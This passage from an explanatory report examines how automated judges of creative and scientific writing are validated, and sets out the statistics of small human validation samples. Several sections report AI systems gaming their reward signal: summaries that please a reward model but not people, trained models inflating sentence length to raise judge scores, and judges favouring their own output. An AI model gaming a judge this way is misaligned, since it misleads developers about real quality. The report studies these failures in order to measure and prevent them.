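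To check the judge, nine students rated stories using the judge's scale and instructions. They had answered a university mailing and only had to be adults who read English well, so they were general readers. If they read one story per prompt, they gave 4,500 scores in total. The judge's scores correlated with the students' average at between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the quality being rated, and the two sets of scores had almost identical means.

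The identical means are weaker evidence than the correlations, because the stories' scores hardly differed. For the use of scientific ideas, the students' average scores were so close together that giving every story a 4 would have missed them by about 0.23 points, compared with about 0.17 for the judge. The correlations are better evidence because it is hard to rank stories correctly when their scores are this close. But Li and colleagues don't report how well the nine students agreed with one another, so we can't tell how near the judge came to the agreement ceiling.

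A bigger problem with using this check to support a ranking is that the students read only stories from the researchers' own method, which the judge ranked first. The judge gave that method 4.04 for world-building and the runner-up 3.74, but the students' ratings can't show whether readers would see the same difference. Nine students could have tested the ranking with the same amount of work by reading 20 stories from each of the five set-ups.

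Li and colleagues had reason to suspect errors tied to particular systems. GPT-4o, the judge, gave its own stories the highest scores of any writer's, but they did less well on automatic measures of novelty. The researchers suggest that it may have favoured its own work. The students didn't read those stories either.

### Leaderboards for creative writing

EQ-Bench Creative Writing and WritingBench both rank language models by a judge's scores for their writing. Fein and colleagues argue that both benchmarks were designed to test the models' writing and rely on the assumption that a prompted judge is reliable.

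EQ-Bench tests candidate judges in a separate benchmark called Judgemark. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes an early version, in which each candidate scored creative writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. EQ-Bench then compared the candidate's scores with the 19 models' results on the leaderboards for its own test of emotional intelligence and for Chatbot Arena, the voting site described earlier.

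This check takes little work because nobody has to read the stories, and it can expose a judge that ranks very poorly. But both leaderboards mostly reflect how capable a model is in general. A judge that gave high scores for long words and tidy grammar might pass, because more capable models tend to produce both. The check would also count against a judge that correctly gave low scores to a very capable model that writes dull fiction.

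The later versions of these projects still need human readers. EQ-Bench now lists a third version of Creative Writing and a second of Judgemark, but its documentation warns that it doesn't correct for a judge favouring its own output. WritingBench covers many kinds of professional and practical writing, so agreement could be high across the whole benchmark but poor on stories.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, uses expert creative writers instead of an automated judge for its Hemingway-bench leaderboard. It argues that visitors to voting sites often spend only seconds on each comparison and miss faults such as a character who sits down in a booth and later falls off a chair. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in saying so. Anyone who publishes a leaderboard with human judges also still needs to report how often the judges agree.

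### Children's writing

The best-documented agreement between automated judges and people comes from schools. For ten years, No More Marking has used the method described in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, in which teachers compare pieces in pairs instead of marking each one against a rubric. The company first asked a language model for marks directly, but *Can you find the AI howler?* explains that the model sometimes made gross errors. The company now has the model compare pieces, as the teachers do.

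*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon) reports that two people agree on the better piece about 85% of the time, and that automated judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate the agreement ceiling, a person would pick the shared preference about 92% of the time and an automated judge about 89%, so the judge would be nearly as good as one more human reader.

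Two other pieces of evidence don't depend on agreement over single pairs. When the company split schools between human and automated judges, pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well in both groups. In Australian schools, the judges' scores rose with pupils' age as researchers expect, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Judging children's writing is a different task from judging literature. Children's writing varies widely in quality, which makes it easier for two readers to agree. The expert readers of literary excerpts described earlier agreed on roughly 70% of pairs when the AI had only been prompted. A judge that can tell a nine-year-old's work from a six-year-old's may still be unable to tell which of two published stories is better. Christodoulou and Wheadon don't say how many pieces, people or comparisons their figures are based on, and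 they work for the company that sells the service.

Their most useful practice is to keep checking the judge. People make 10% of the comparisons, which is enough for two people to see every piece. After each assessment, Christodoulou reads the pieces on which people and the judge disagreed most. She reports that most of those disagreements come from a person pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that the exam regulator doesn't allow AI alone to decide a student's mark for formal qualifications in England.

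Continued checking also matters because pupils and teachers can adapt to the judge. Christodoulou and Wheadon note that if it rewards long-winded essays, teachers will eventually teach pupils to write them. So far, Christodoulou hasn't found a systematic way to earn an undeserved top mark, but a language model in training can try far more loopholes than one person can.

### Why a judge used for training needs a separate check

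A judge can pass validation and still become unreliable when a model is trained on its scores. Suppose a judge agrees with readers on most stories but overrates any that end with a wistful one-line paragraph. If only 3 of the 100 validation stories end that way, this can lower agreement by at most three percentage points, and the judge will probably pass. Training then rewards those endings until nearly every story has one, and the original agreement figure no longer applies. Agreement can also fall without training, as it did when LitBench's reward model judged AI stories instead of human ones.

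OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) showed that a judge can become misleading as systems are trained against it. The researchers trained a reward model, which served as the judge, on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained writing systems against it to different degrees. At first, people liked the new summaries more. With further training, people liked them less, even though the unchanged reward model kept predicting that they were improving.

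The experiment used summaries, which readers can at least check for the main points. A system writing fiction has more ways to get a high rating from an automated judge without pleasing readers, so there is no obvious reason to expect fiction to be safer.

Picking the judge's favourite from many drafts can cause the same problem without any training. In the one-person experiment described in *on slop 1*, a model rewrote a paragraph and a judge selected the best version. The experimenter thought the winner was worse than the original. In blind comparisons of human text with a model's rewrites, the experimenter preferred the human text 90% of the time and the judge preferred it only 5% of the time.

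The post explains why the writer can't simply choose the draft with the lowest score. A very low score may mean that the draft is plain and good, but it may also mean that the draft is broken. The experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it, because one reader's taste was the only standard. It still shows why someone should read the texts that the judge selects.

Some developers use the same model as both writer and judge. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot first trained its Kimi K2 model on preference data to make it a competent judge, then had it score pairs of its own responses against three rubrics. Any weakness in the model's taste could still affect both what it writes and what it rewards. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) warns that feedback from uncalibrated models or people can lead to reward hacking,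 in which a system earns high scores without doing the task well. It also reports that language models preferred their own prose to the work of Nobel Prize winners.

### Meta's attempt to repair a judge

In September 2026, Meta's researchers announced a way to correct a judge's preference for AI prose, and in October they published the full report, *Aligning Autoresearch*. They started from the finding described earlier, that judges preferred AI-written sections of scientific papers to the published ones in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When a judge instead used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had generated for each section, it scored the AI version higher every time.

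The researchers then tried to improve the rubric using 52 sections from 13 papers. A language model repeatedly revised the instructions for generating rubrics so that the published sections would score higher than the AI ones. On five papers held back from this process, the AI sections scored 4.2 points higher before any revision, while the published sections scored 2.8 points higher with the best revision. The original rubrics had listed everything a section could mention, so authors lost points for leaving things out, whereas the revised rubrics rewarded them for being selective and concise.

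The report's results suggest that these rubrics measure some kind of quality and don't merely detect human prose, as an earlier section said they might. Human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when they came from well-written papers, by 0.95 when they came from average ones and by only 0.37 when they came from poorly written ones. If the rubrics rewarded any sign of human authorship, the three gaps should have been about equal. This evidence depends on how well the papers were sorted by writing quality.

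Next, the researchers trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write sections that would score highly on the new rubrics. After the first round of training, they produced a second set of rubrics aimed at the remaining faults and trained on both sets. They used a third set only for testing. The table gives the model's scores on a scale where the published human section scores 10.

| Rubrics | Before training | After round one | After round two |
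|---|---|---|---|
| First set, used in both rounds | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Second set, used in round two | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Third set, never used in training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

After round one, the model appeared to write better than the human authors on the first set, but its score had dropped by a third on the second set and had not improved on the third. The rise on the third set after round two is better evidence of progress, because the model had not trained on those rubrics. But the same method produced all three sets, so they could all fail to catch the same problems.

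The researchers found one such blind spot when they applied the method to fiction. The model had to continue passages from out-of-copyright books, many of them by prize-winning authors. Training raised the judge's score from 2.8 to 8.2, but it also lengthened the average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the originals. When the researchers added a simple program that rewarded sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation closer to the originals, the average fell to 20 words and the judge's score stayed at 8.2, so the score did not reflect a large change in style that a short program could measure.

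### The 38 human verdicts

Human readers played a small part in the study. In a blind comparison using their own papers, the researchers compared sections the model wrote before and after training, and preferred the trained model's 16 times to 2. They did the same with story continuations and preferred the trained model's 19 times to 1. Both results are too lopsided to be luck, but there were too few verdicts to estimate the preference precisely.

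The researchers' blind comparisons are good evidence that training improved a weak starting point. People who wrote a paper know what its introduction should contain, and the researchers give specific reasons for their choices, such as the untrained model cramming the whole paper into one section and filling stories with clichéd similes. But they had also designed the method and knew what kind of writing it should produce, so they may have recognised the trained model's work even with the labels hidden. For the stories, they also weren't a panel of literary experts.

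The main gap is that no reader compared the trained model's sections with the human originals. The score of 9.6 out of 10 implies that the model's sections are almost as good as the published ones, but the 38 verdicts don't test that. The originals were already available, so the researchers could have included them in the same blind comparisons. They also report no human check for a third task, Wikipedia articles, where training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0.

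Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work with the statement "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the human evidence for that statement was 38 verdicts, 18 of them by researchers on their own papers. The full report is more careful, calling the human studies small and preliminary and concluding that the higher scores correspond to writing that readers "may judge better".

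### What each project validated

| Project | Kind of writing | What people or other rankings confirmed | What the project assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Very short science fiction | The judge's scores for one system's stories | That the judge is as accurate on the other four systems |
| EQ-Bench, early Judgemark | Creative writing | The judge's ranking of 19 models, against other leaderboards | That good writers rank much as good chatbots do |
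| Meta, papers | Scientific prose, not fiction | The trained model beats the untrained one | That rubric scores can compare the model with human authors |
| Meta, stories | Continuations of published fiction | The trained model beats the untrained one | The same, and that the researchers' taste matches that of literary readers |
| Christodoulou and Wheadon | School writing, not literary fiction | The judge's choices on individual pairs | That agreement will last as pupils and teachers adapt |

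The school project's evidence matches its claim most closely. The project uses the judge to compare pupils' work and tests it on the same kind of comparison, with agreement between people as the standard. It also keeps collecting human verdicts, so it can test its last assumption as it goes.

Unlike the other projects, Meta had readers check whether the system trained with its judge had improved, rather than whether the judge was right about individual texts. That is what a developer most wants to know after a training run, but a judge could pass this test and still be unreliable at choosing between two good stories. A judge that agreed closely with readers at the start, as OpenAI's did, could also fail it. A project that trains against a judge therefore needs both checks, and it needs to repeat the check on the trained system as training continues.

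The evidence for fiction is thin. Li and colleagues used students as readers, and Meta used its own researchers. Neither project reports how often two readers agreed on the same story, and without that figure we can't tell whether an automated judge could have done better.

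## What a small sample of expert verdicts can show

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that researchers rarely justify how many texts they use to check a judge. Often, experts rate a convenient set of texts, and researchers replace the experts with the judge if its agreement with their ratings passes some threshold. A few dozen verdicts are enough to support some conclusions but far too few for others.

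### Confidence intervals

Suppose a judge agrees with an expert on 16 of 20 pairs of stories, or 80%. Another 20 pairs would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range that accounts for this chance variation. If someone drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate of agreement over all the pairs the samples came from.

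*Position*, a paper on small evaluations (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), notes that people often misread this as a 95% chance that the true figure lies in one particular range. The mistake does little harm here. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely does support that reading, and it gives almost the same range for 16 of 20.

The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of items. For 16 of 20, that gives about 62% to 98%. But if the judge agrees on all 20 pairs, the formula gives a range of 100% to 100%, as if 20 pairs had removed all doubt. The Wilson interval avoids this:

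centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 16 agreements out of 20, the centre is 75.2% and the half-width is 16.8 points, so the interval runs from 58% to 92%. The centre is closer to 50% than the observed 80% is, almost as if the sample had included two more agreements and two more disagreements. With 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

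The table gives calculated ranges for several sample sizes. The last column shows the highest failure rate still plausible when an expert has found no failures.

| Texts or pairs | Observed agreement of 80% | Observed correlation of 0.5 | No failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 0.07 to 0.77 | up to 13.9% |
| 30 | 63% to 90% | 0.17 to 0.73 | up to 9.5% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 0.26 to 0.68 | up to 5.8% |
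| 100 | 71% to 87% | 0.34 to 0.63 | up to 3.0% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 0.39 to 0.60 | up to 1.5% |

Precision is expensive, because halving the width of a range takes about four times as many texts.

A lopsided result can be convincing even in a small sample. In Meta's blind story comparisons, the trained model won 19 of 20, which gives an interval of 76% to 99% for its win rate. It also won 16 of 18 comparisons of paper sections, which gives an interval of 67% to 97%, so even the low end of each interval is a clear majority.

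These intervals account only for the chance involved in picking the texts. They don't account for the possibility that the readers were unusual, and they are too narrow if many of the texts share a prompt.

Calculating the range for a correlation takes one more step, because a correlation can't go above 1. The usual method converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the results back. For a correlation of 0.5 on 30 texts, the converted value is 0.55 and the margin is 0.38, so the range is 0.17 to 0.73. At the low end, the judge's scores would barely predict the expert's. If two readers' ratings correlated at 0.4, even a perfect judge could reach only 0.63 against a single reader, and the high end is above that. With 30 texts, you therefore can't tell a nearly useless judge from an excellent one. The method also assumes that both sets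 of scores roughly follow a bell curve, so it is unreliable when a judge gives nearly everything full marks.

### Rare failures

Some of a judge's faults are rare but serious, such as giving top marks to a story that breaks off mid-sentence. Suppose an expert checks the judge's verdicts on 30 random texts and finds no such failure. If the judge failed on 10% of all texts, the chance of this result would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a failure rate above 10%, but a judge with a 5% failure rate would produce it about one time in five.

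Dividing 3 by the number of clean texts gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 clean texts, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. Even 1% may be too high for training, because it would mean about 1,000 seriously wrong scores on the 100,000 or so samples that Ye and Benton's full training could take.

The sample may also contain no texts that would reveal the fault. If 3% of stories end with a wistful one-line paragraph that a judge overrates, about 40% of random samples of 30 will contain no such story. An expert who suspects a particular fault can find it faster by collecting texts likely to trigger it, though the failure rate among those texts won't match the rate in ordinary use.

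### Which intervals work below 100 items

A method for calculating 95% intervals may produce intervals that contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this by simulation, drawing many samples from data with a known true value and calculating an interval from each. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called coverage. The simulation used yes-or-no data with twelve true rates, from 2% to 98%, and ran 2,000 times in each setting. The table gives Arawjo's published coverage figures, which should all be close to 95%.

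| Data and method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Yes or no, textbook formula | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Yes or no, percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Scores from 1 to 5, percentile bootstrap | 92.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| Scores from 1 to 5, logit-t | 96.1% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

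The percentile bootstrap is popular because it works for almost any measure. It draws thousands of new samples from the original one, allowing repeats, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. But it can only reuse what is already in the sample. If a judge is right on 98% of texts, a sample of 15 will contain no errors 74% of the time. The new samples will then contain no errors either, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100% and misses the true value.

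Very high and very low rates like that one account for much of the bootstrap's poor average. When Arawjo drew samples from real benchmark results instead, the bootstrap's coverage was 86% with 15 items, 94% with 50 and 95% with 100. For scores from 1 to 5, its intervals were only slightly too narrow, even in the simulated data. Arawjo still advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and the advice is easy to follow because the alternatives are just as quick to run. The alternative for yes-or-no data is the Wilson interval. For scores, Arawjo recommends the logit-t interval, which stretches the scale before calculating the range so that the range can't run past either end.

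Bowyer and colleagues reached the same conclusion about yes-or-no data from their own simulations, in which the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. They recommend either a Wilson or a Bayesian interval.

The bootstrap did worst when Arawjo compared two systems on the same yes-or-no items. Its coverage was 63% with 15 items and only 89% with 100. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for this case. That interval was too cautious, with coverage of 99% at 15 items and 97% at 100, but its coverage did not fall below 90% in any setting.

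Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says this cutoff is loosely based on the simulations, in which limiting false findings without missing real ones was hardest at 15 items. A sample that meets this minimum can still be far too small to be useful. If a judge agrees with an expert on 12 of 15 texts, the Wilson interval for their agreement rate runs from 55% to 93%.

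### Telling two judges apart

A developer choosing between two judges needs a much larger sample than one who wants to know whether a judge works at all. Suppose one judge agrees with the experts on 75% of texts and the other on 70%. Studies usually aim for 80% power, which means that they would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. If the experts check each judge on separate texts, the number needed per judge is roughly:

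texts per judge = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates, and 7.85 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 80% power. The formula gives about 1,250 texts per judge, or 2,500 expert verdicts in total. Because it divides by the square of the difference between the rates, detecting half the difference takes about four times as many texts.

Comparing two judges takes fewer expert verdicts if both judge the same texts. Each verdict then counts for both judges, and features of an item that affect both systems cancel out, as Bowyer and colleagues explain. Only the texts on which exactly one judge matches the experts help show which judge is better. If those make up a fifth of the total, about 630 shared texts are enough. The better judge would be the only one to match the experts on about 79 texts, and the other judge would be the only one to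 match them on about 47.

The comparison takes fewer texts when the judges' mistakes overlap more. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one judge is right on 40% of texts, and the comparison takes about 1,250 shared texts. If their mistakes overlap enough that exactly one judge is right on only 10% of texts, about 310 are enough.

Now suppose the developer has only 50 shared texts, and on a fifth of them one judge is right and the other is wrong. The weaker judge would tie or beat the better one about one time in four. Choosing the judge with the higher score is still sensible if both cost the same, but the result wouldn't support a published claim that one judge is better.

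The same sample of 50 can be enough to identify a bad judge. If a judge picks the experts' preferred text in 26 of 50 pairs, the interval for its agreement rate is 39% to 65%, so its true agreement is very unlikely to be 70%. Singh and colleagues tested a judge on only 30 pairs and found 40% agreement with their reader. The interval is 25% to 58%, which is low enough to make that judge a poor substitute for the reader.

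Arawjo found a similar pattern with real data from a task that has correct answers. A small language model sorted customer support tickets using eight prompts, and Arawjo repeatedly drew samples from a full set of 120 tickets. With 20 tickets, choosing the prompt with the highest score would have missed the best one 43% of the time, and the recommended intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the samples. With 80 tickets, the intervals ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of the samples, along with about two of the other seven, but left the rest unranked. Creative writing is probably harder, because experts' verdicts are noisier than correct answers.

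### Kappa when almost every text passes

Kappa can vary widely when one verdict is rare. Suppose an expert and a judge read the same 50 stories and each fail three. The table shows how kappa depends on how many stories they both fail.

| Stories failed by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 88% | −0.06 |

If just one of the stories the judge fails is different, kappa can drop from respectable to poor. The other 44 or more stories, which the judge and the experts both passed, hardly affect it. For detecting bad stories, the sample is effectively three. A report should give all four counts (both pass, both fail, and the two kinds of disagreement) so that readers can see how few stories kappa depends on.

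Splitting the sample makes this worse. *ProactBench* (2026), a chatbot benchmark, has several hundred human ratings but only about four items for each combination of model and situation. The paper rightly acknowledges that this is too few to estimate kappa for each model, and claims only that its judge is accurate enough to compare overall pass rates.

Kappa is less precise than raw agreement even when each side wins half of the pairwise comparisons. Chance agreement is then 50%, which makes kappa's interval twice as wide. If a judge agrees with an expert on 35 of 50 such pairs, raw agreement is 70%, with an interval of 56% to 81%, and kappa is 0.40, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.62.

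### Ten qualities, ten chances of a false finding

Many studies report a judge's agreement with experts separately for qualities such as plot, character and style. Suppose a judge's scores are unrelated to the experts' on all ten qualities in a rubric, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The qualities in a rubric usually overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. If a paper then highlights the one quality on which its judge agreed with the experts, that agreement may be due to chance.

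One remedy is to name the most important quality before collecting any verdicts and treat the rest as exploratory. Another is to widen all the intervals. For small samples, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which makes each interval wide enough to give a 95% chance that all of them contain the true values. With ten qualities, each needs a 99.5% interval. If a judge agrees with the expert on 40 of 50 texts, the interval for its agreement rate widens from 67%–89% to 61%–91%.

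Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't make a poor interval method reliable. The eight prompts for sorting tickets make 28 pairs. Even with the Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference between two prompts in about 90% of Arawjo's samples of 20 tickets. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of samples.

The same problem affects anyone who tries many judges, or many prompts for one judge, and keeps the best. Suppose ten judges all have a true agreement rate of 70% and make unrelated mistakes. On 50 texts, the best will typically score about 80%. To get a fair estimate, they have to test the winner again on new texts. Calderon and colleagues' replacement test compares the judge with each human reader in turn, so they correct for multiple comparisons.

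### "No significant difference" isn't equivalence

A small study will often miss a large difference between an automated judge and an expert, so finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally good. Suppose the judge's true rate of agreement with a reference panel is ten percentage points lower than another expert's, and that on a fifth of texts exactly one of the two matches the panel. A study of 50 texts would find no significant difference about seven times in ten. With fewer texts, that result would be even more likely, so developers who treat it as proof of equality have a better chance of getting it from a weaker study.

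*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of how readily language models give in under attack, compared its judge with people on 30 shared items. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395, and people agreed with the judge at 0.405 to 0.469. The paper calls these figures similar and suggests that most of the disagreement comes from ambiguous cases rather than a systematic failure of the judge. That may be true, but 30 items are weak evidence for it. If the two possible verdicts were about equally common, a kappa of 0.4 would have an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.67. Using the same items for both comparisons helps somewhat, but the judge could still be considerably worse than a second person.

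A better approach is to decide beforehand how much worse than an expert the judge may be, and then check whether the whole interval for the difference stays within that margin. Suppose the judge matches the panel on 34 of 50 texts and another expert matches it on 35. If only the judge matches on five texts and only the expert on six, the Bonett–Price interval runs from about 16 percentage points worse to 12 points better. A developer who can accept a judge ten points worse than an expert doesn't yet have enough evidence to accept this one. If the judge and the expert really are equally good, and on a fifth of texts one matches the panel and the other doesn't, the developer needs about 160 texts for an 80% chance of showing that the judge is no more than ten points worse, and about 630 for a margin of five points.

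### How many verdicts each claim needs

A test of whether a judge can rank writing systems needs enough systems as well as enough texts. A judge that ordered three systems at random would match the experts' order one time in six. With five systems, it would get a perfect match one time in 120, and a match with at most one pair of neighbouring systems swapped one time in 24.

The experts' own ranking also has to be reliable. Showing with 80% power that they prefer one system's stories to those of the next system in the ranking takes about 200 comparisons if they do so 60% of the time, and about 780 if they do so only 55% of the time. Ranking five closely spaced systems could therefore take 800 comparisons or more. By then the experts have ranked those systems themselves, so checking the judge this way is worthwhile only if it will go on to rank other, similar systems.

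The calculations below use 95% confidence and, except for the row on rare failures, 80% power. They assume randomly chosen texts that don't share prompts.

| Claim about the judge | Sample needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance at picking the better text | About 50 pairs if its true agreement is 70%, or 200 if it is 60% | Calculation |
| Fit to rank systems | At least five systems, with about 200 expert comparisons per neighbouring pair if experts prefer one 60% of the time | Calculation |
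| Five points more accurate than another judge (75% against 70%) | About 630 shared texts if exactly one judge is right on a fifth of them, or 1,250 separate texts per judge | Calculation |
| Close to an expert | About 160 shared texts for a margin of ten points, or 630 for five | Calculation |
| Able to replace a reader, by a formal test | 50 to 100 texts and at least three readers | Published recommendation, Calderon and colleagues |
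| Free of rare failures | 60 texts without a failure to show a rate below 5%, or 300 for below 1% | Calculation |
| Any statistical claim at all | At least 15 items | Published cutoff, Arawjo |

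## Choosing the texts and the readers

A sample of the right size can still be much less informative than it seems if the texts aren't chosen at random or if many of them share a prompt.

### The pool of texts

A validation sample supports claims only about the pool of texts it came from, so the first step is to describe which systems wrote the texts in that pool and the texts' genres, lengths and prompts. "The judge agrees with our editors about crime and fantasy stories of 800 to 1,500 words that these five systems write for our users' prompts" is specific enough to check, while "The judge works for creative writing" is too vague to sample from. For a pairwise judge, the pool consists of pairs of texts, and the description should include which systems are compared with each other.

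Once the developer has listed the pool, a computer can draw the sample at random. People who choose by eye tend to pick the texts they remember, which are often the best and the worst, and such texts make a judge look good. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with an expert's over the whole pool, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The same judge's correlation would be about 0.62 on only the texts that the expert scored in the top and bottom tenths, and about 0.16 on only the middle half.

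*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) points out that even a large sample can misrepresent its target if the selection was biased. For example, ten thousand stories from one website may not represent stories published elsewhere.

### Sampling within groups

A simple random sample of 60 stories from five systems would contain about 12 from each, but one system could easily get 7 and another 17. To avoid this, the developer can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the pool into groups, called strata, and drawing at random within each one. Systems and genres are obvious choices.

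The judge's own scores are a less obvious basis for choosing texts, but a good one. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, took large sets of chatbot answers that people had already compared, hid most of the verdicts, and tested how well different samples recovered the average human verdict. Their reference method sorted the answers into ten groups by judge score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. In eight tests, samples that ignored the judge's scores had a squared error 7% to 62% higher than the reference method. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

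Sometimes a developer wants more texts from one group than its share of the total would justify, and then has to weight the results to get the overall figure. In this example, a judge has scored 1,000 stories, and the experts and the judge each decide whether a story is good enough to publish.

| Judge's score out of ten | Stories in the pool | Stories the experts read | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
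| 0 to 4 | 500 | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 5 to 7 | 300 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| 8 to 10 | 200 | 40 | 30 (75%) |

The judge and the experts agree on 72 of the 100 stories, but 72% is the wrong figure for the pool, because the sample has too few of the low-scoring stories, where agreement is highest. The right calculation multiplies each group's agreement by its share of the pool:

0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 75% = 78%

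*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a sample of this kind to check its judges. For each score, experts assessed 15 answers from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's score levels. As the paper notes, the agreement between experts and judges describes this sample, not the benchmark's output as a whole.

Extra readings should go to close calls when the judge will apply a fixed cutoff, since errors there change decisions, and to high scores when it will pick the best of many drafts or train a writing system. If a judge chooses one draft out of 64, users see only the drafts it scores highest, and a random sample of 60 drafts would contain about one of them. Concentrating readings in this way widens the margin of error for overall agreement. In the example above, the margin is about 8.4 points, compared with 7.7 if the experts had read 50,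 30 and 20 stories from the three groups.

In theory, an overall figure is most precise when the experts read more texts from the groups where their verdicts vary most. But nobody knows which groups those are until the experts have read some of the texts. Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence as a guide instead. For one question-answering system, the judge rated the answers in its top-scoring group as almost certainly good, so the allocation formula cut that group's share of 250 human verdicts from 25 to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers, and the squared error rose by 72%. For another system, the same formula halved the error. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, which can't go wrong in this way.

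Shifting readings to where a judge is weaker can also bring only a small gain. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study of empathetic conversation in which a judge's agreement with experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. But in the paper's own calculations for two groups, moving human reviews to the group where the judge was weaker reduced the number needed by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the gap between the groups was more moderate.

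Using too many groups also increases the error. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 verdicts had to cover 40 groups, and 30 of the groups got only two each. Halving the number of score levels reduced the error. A panel that will read 60 stories can't cover all 100 combinations of five systems, four genres and five score levels. With five systems and three score levels, it would have four stories for each of the 15 combinations, which is about the minimum.

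### Stories that share a prompt

Ten stories from one prompt hold less information than ten stories from ten prompts. If the judge misunderstands an unusual prompt, it may misjudge every story written for it. The usual formula for how many independent stories a sample is worth is:

independent stories = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of stories, m is the number per prompt, and r is the correlation between results for stories that share a prompt. With ten stories from each of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the sample gives as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 36, independent stories. If the judge agrees with an expert on 80% of the 100 stories, the interval for its agreement rate is roughly 64% to 90%, compared with 71% to 87% if all 100 were independent.

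| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Worth this many independent stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 5 | 56 |
| 50 | 2 | 83 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 48 |

The 1,000 stories in the last row provide less information than two stories from each of 50 prompts. At this correlation, stories from ten prompts can't provide more information than 50 independent stories, no matter how many are collected.

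The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the margin of error for language models' scores on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin.

Whether a developer needs this adjustment depends on how the texts were sampled. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, explain that it applies when researchers sample groups from a larger population and then sample items within those groups. Ten prompts that stand for everything users might ask are a sample of this kind. If a writing contest has only ten prompts and the judge will never be used on others, those prompts are the whole population, and it matters much less that texts share them. Spreading the sample over many prompts is better than relying on a correction to the margin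 afterwards, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction is unreliable in small samples.

Shared prompts do help when comparing writing systems, for the same reason that testing two judges on the same texts does. With a correlation of 0.2, having both systems write for the same prompts narrows the margin of error for the difference by about 11%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that this paired design was generally more efficient for comparing translation systems. A sensible compromise for fiction is to have every system write one story for each prompt and use as many prompts as the budget allows.

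### More texts or more readers per text

A developer who can collect 300 verdicts can have one expert read each of 300 stories or five experts read each of 60. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about which is better.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, favour rating more texts over rating each text more than once. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from professional translators and used them to simulate thousands of smaller studies. Rankings of the translation systems were more repeatable when each translation had one rating than when half as many had two. Two translators often ranked the systems differently on a single document, but they agreed more over all the documents they shared. Kendall's tau rose from an average of 0.40 to 0.69 for German and from 0.29 to 0.85 for Chinese.

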